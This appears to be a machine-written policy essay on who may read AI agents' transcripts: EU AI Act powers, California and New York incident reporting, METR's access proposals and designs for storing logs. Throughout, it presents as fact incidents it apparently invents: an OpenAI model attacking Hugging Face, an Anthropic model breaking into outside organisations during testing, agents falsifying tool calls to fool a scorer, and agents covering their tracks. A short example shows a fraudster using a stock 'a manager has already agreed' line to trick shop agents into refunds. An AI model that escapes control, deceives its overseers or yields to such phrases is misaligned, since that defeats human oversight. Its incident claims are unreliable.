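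None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

### What the Commission can demand about general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and most agents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, through its AI Office. Under Article 91, it can require a provider to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model if that information isn't enough, or to investigate EU-wide risks. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and can request access to the model through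 an API or other technical means, including to its source code.

These powers and the logging duties provide different information. Suppose the AI Office gave the model behind the shop's agent 50 made-up refund requests and it paid 40 of them without approval. The office would know that the model was easy to fool, but not what happened to Ruth Okafor's £240. A log would record one payment but show little about how often the model makes that mistake.

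Article 91 is broad enough to cover transcripts if the Commission needs them to judge compliance. But the Act does not require providers of general-purpose models to log ordinary use. Providers whose models pose systemic risk must document serious incidents, but this is of limited help if they have already deleted the underlying records. A provider with a zero-retention contract could answer the Commission's request honestly and completely without producing any conversations.

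The first test of these powers concerns the summer's hacking incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission is looking into OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and a similar case at Anthropic, whose model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews story, the AI Office sent both companies requests for information after deciding that the documents they had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". These categories could include transcripts, but she did not mention them.

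By 6 December the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, which does not fit agents that escaped from a laboratory. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Act could apply in another way, if the incidents are treated as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the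 exemption prevails, the Commission will not be able to demand some of the transcripts most worth reading, since companies often test their most capable models, with the fewest safeguards, before release.

### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents to the state. New York's legislature amended its law to bring it close to California's, but kept a shorter reporting deadline.

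| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| What a report contains | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model | The date, why the incident qualifies, and a short plain description |
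| Logs | Not required | Not required |

A company could satisfy either law with a page of text. Either state's attorney general could still seek logs through a subpoena or lawsuit, as in any other investigation, but neither law requires the company to keep them. SB 53 requires developers to keep, for five years, whatever they redact from the safety documents it makes them publish, but it doesn't require them to keep transcripts.

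The incidents that qualify are also extreme. Under SB 53, they include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face hack fits neither category. It might fit another, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents falsified tool calls during a test of hacking ability to fool a scorer that didn't exist, and lawyers could dispute whether that qualifies.

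California exempts the reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. Outside researchers will therefore learn roughly how many incidents there were but will not see the evidence.

### Access by consent

For now, outsiders who want to read transcripts mostly depend on the company's agreement. METR set out what it would want in a proposal of 28 July 2026, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the investigators would need to:

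- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments to reconstruct what happened;
- interview staff;
- search the training data with a language model, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred in training.

In the most thorough investigations, they would also retrain the model without parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR acknowledged that all this could take weeks or months, and suggested starting with narrower investigations to establish the basic facts quickly.

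The investigation at OpenAI a few weeks later met the second and third of these conditions fairly well but failed the first. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the company had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it shows why any rule on preserving evidence should cover the model as well as the transcripts and provide a supervised way to run it.

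On 14 October METR also proposed assessments of models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour and goals match what people intend. Its list of what assessors would need includes both transcripts and computing capacity. Computing capacity deserves as much attention as transcripts, because the transcripts from OpenAI would have been of little use without the credits that paid for analysing them.

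Anthropic has since promised more than any law requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published a day after METR's proposal, the company said it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. It is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Evaluators must have expertise in testing frontier models and own no shares in the company they assess. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants people who have seen the evidence to publish their conclusions.

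The older terms were much weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of a report from August using only the report itself, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. Whatever the new terms are, Anthropic granted them and could presumably end them.

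METR had already negotiated better terms with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies gave it more non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier projects. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and in some they covered their tracks. The companies took part without a legal duty to do so, but the report would not have covered a company that refused.

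"Access" can mean very different things in these agreements. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate it into access to the model, information about the model, and time. They combine these into three levels:

1. *AL1*: the evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers, with minimal information about how it works.
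2. *AL2*: the evaluator also sees some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and gets substantial information.
3. *AL3*: the evaluator can examine all the internals and retrain the model, with comprehensive information.

The paper is meant to define "appropriate" access, which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for but doesn't define. Time is often the scarcest of the three. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

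These levels are for testing what a model can do. The information the paper describes is mainly about training data, settings, internal test results and safeguards. An evaluator could therefore have AL3 access and never see a trace from a customer. Anyone negotiating access to records of use should request those records explicitly.

Companies and evaluators also disagree about who decides. The Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessments as something developers may arrange "where appropriate", at the times and depths most likely to be informative. Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, objects to relying on either side's private judgment. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. An accountant can certify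 a company's books without publishing them because accountants agree on how to check them. Without such agreement, other researchers need to see the evidence. This is a good argument for publishing test results and excerpts from test transcripts, but a much weaker one for publishing customers' conversations, which any outsider would have to read in private.

### Four ways to hold the records

Whoever has the right to read traces, someone has to store them until they are read. The refund is a simple test of any arrangement because it involves one shop, one host and one payment service. For a harder test, suppose a fraudster learns that many shops' agents will issue a refund when told "a manager has already agreed", and uses the sentence to collect refunds from 40 shops in a month, each too small for anyone to investigate. The shops rent models from three hosting companies, and all of them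 use the same payment service.

| Arrangement | The £240 refund | The 40 shops |
|---|---|---|
| The operator answers requests | Works if the shop kept the trace and is honest | Slow; some records expire before anyone asks |
| The operator hosts a query system | Finds the refund without exposing other customers | Works if all the shops use the same fields and customer codes |
| An independent body holds copies | Works even if the shop later deletes its own trace | One search finds the pattern |
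| The regulator collects everything | Works without anyone's cooperation | One search finds the pattern, perhaps before any complaint |

*The operator answers requests.* Article 21 works this way, and it may be enough for the refund. An investigator writes to the shop, gets the trace, and checks it against the payment service's list and any tree head that an outside witness holds. With 40 shops, she learns whom to ask next only as each reply arrives. The first shop identifies the payment service, whose list names the other 39 shops, and those shops identify the other two hosts. If every reply takes 15 days, the last hosts receive their requests on day 45. Under the usual terms, they delete prompts within 30 days, so the prompts will already be gone. An order to preserve records would help, but the investigator can't send one to a company she hasn't identified yet.

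*The operator hosts a query system.* An investigator could send all 40 shops the same program, which returns only refunds over £100 with no recorded approver. To discover that one person was behind the refunds, she would need a customer code that is the same at every shop. The payment service could supply one for each receiving account, much as the Consolidated Audit Trail gives each investor a single code at every broker. She would still have to know which shops to query, and a small shop may not be able to run such a system. The hosting companies could run it for their customers, but as hosts they do not see the approvals.

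*An independent body holds copies.* In aviation, a similar nonprofit pools airlines' flight data. If the body held times, tool names, amounts, approvers' codes and account codes, it could find the fraudster with one search, without needing the conversations, and tell all 40 shops the same day to preserve the matching text. It could find a refund that a shop had never reported only by comparing its copies with the payment service's list.

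Such a body could also hold the text in a form it cannot read on its own. The shop would encrypt each conversation and split the key into three parts, any two of which would decrypt the conversation. The shop, the independent body and a court would each keep one part, so the body and the court could open the conversation together if the shop refused to cooperate. Cryptographers have known how to split keys like this since 1979. It would be harder to ensure that the court opened only the conversations it had good reason to open.

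If the regulator collected everything, investigators would have the most information and need the least cooperation. The state would also hold every complaint that customers make to shops.

A small independent index, with the text kept at the shop, seems the best of the four for incidents that involve more than one company. It would be excessive for the refund alone, which needs only a retention rule and someone with the right to ask for the records.

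### Surveillance, theft, trade secrets and the incentive to record less

A government that held people's conversations with AI systems could search them for reasons unrelated to AI. The law can limit the purposes for which officials may search, but a later government can change that law and will still have the data. The state can also reach records that companies hold, as the court order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations showed. But in that case OpenAI could object, a judge had to weigh the objection, and the publishers got far fewer conversations than they had first proposed. Those obstacles are worth keeping, which is a strong reason not to collect text centrally, though not a reason to avoid collecting amounts and approval codes.

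A central store would also let thieves take every shop's records in a single break-in. Even expert evaluators are targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and had later probed its public systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A specialist running a central store may still guard records better than a furniture shop does. Suppose each of the 40 shops has a 2 percent chance of a breach in a year, and a central store has a 1 percent chance. On average, the shops would lose 0.8 shops' worth of records a year, and the central store would lose 0.4. But a breach of the central store would expose the customers of all 40 shops at once. When the records include conversations about illness and debt, that risk probably matters more than the average loss. Keeping the text out of the store, or encrypting it with a split key, removes most of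 the harm.

Companies' fear for their trade secrets is partly justified. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator can work out details of a model's architecture from its output probabilities, and that someone who reviews several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. They recommend safeguards from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of every file an evaluator opens, and rooms where people can read documents but not remove them. The AI Act also requires authorities to keep what they receive confidential. These measures address the concern about letting outsiders read the records, but not about publishing them. OpenAI made roughly this distinction with the Hugging Face investigators, but it decided for itself what counted as secret, which a regulator or a court would be better placed to judge.

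The last objection, and the hardest to answer, is that a company has a reason to make fewer records if they can be used against it. Courts already punish companies for destroying evidence, but that does little to prevent this, because a company that never switched on content capture hasn't destroyed anything. In US federal courts, a judge may tell a jury to assume that missing electronic records were unfavourable to the company only if it had a duty to preserve them and destroyed them to keep them from the other side.

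The EU's revised product liability rules have a similar gap. They apply to products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. This gives companies a strong incentive to disclose, but only evidence they have. The rules also cover only certain harms, such as injury, damage to property and loss of data, so they would not cover a refund paid by mistake.

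Engineers will keep recording some traces because they need them to fix bugs, but they can usually manage without the approver's name, which investigators need most. The best response is therefore to require a short list of records, so that a missing record is itself a violation. A company then gains nothing by recording less than the list requires, though it may still avoid recording more. Article 12 takes this approach for high-risk systems. For other systems, payment services and insurers could partly enforce record-keeping by refusing to handle or cover payments with no recorded approver.

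### Who could read it all

An office needs staff and computers to make much use of a right to read traces. How many it would need depends mainly on how long the traces are.

The shop's transcripts are short. The whole refund conversation is about 1,800 tokens long by the last model call, so a year of complaints, at 10,000 a day, comes to about 6.6 billion tokens. A language model could read all of them for about $6,600, at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. If people spent two minutes on each complaint, reading one day's complaints would take more than 40 full-time staff. A consumer regulator could therefore afford to have a model screen the transcripts from a few dozen shops and have staff read what it flagged. At OpenAI, by contrast, the analysis cost about $300 per transcript, and people still had to check the results.

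Few people have the skills to do that checking. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, a large sum for a nonprofit in this field. Yet Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" and are struggling to run all the assessments that companies and governments request. METR evaluates models for the main developers while also working with the UK's AISI and giving technical assistance to the European AI Office, which regulates those developers.

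Evaluators' neutrality has also become a political issue. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated advanced AI as a major danger. Such ties are a reason to have several groups with different backgrounds read the same records, though having them does not make an evaluator's finding wrong.

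Funding raises a similar difficulty. AVERI, the auditing nonprofit, took no payment for its work on Google DeepMind's model. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts API credits from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Credits are less of a temptation than cash because they can't cover personal expenses. But the company that provides them can still limit how much an investigator reads, since reading now takes computing power. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, has suggested that the industry pay into a common pool. If the pool paid for computing time as well as staff, a company could not end an investigation by withdrawing its credits.

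Outsiders may also end up with worse tools than the people they are checking. *Model access for third-parties* warns that the gap between the models available inside leading companies and those available to everyone else could grow. An agent built on an unreleased model might then hide things in its transcript that a public model would miss. Lending investigators the stronger model would help, but if that model is the one under investigation, they would have to rely on a model under suspicion to read the evidence, as the Hugging Face team did. They could reduce that risk by having another company's model read the same transcripts and checking any disagreements by hand. But OpenAI would have to allow this, which it did not do for METR's earlier work on monitoring.
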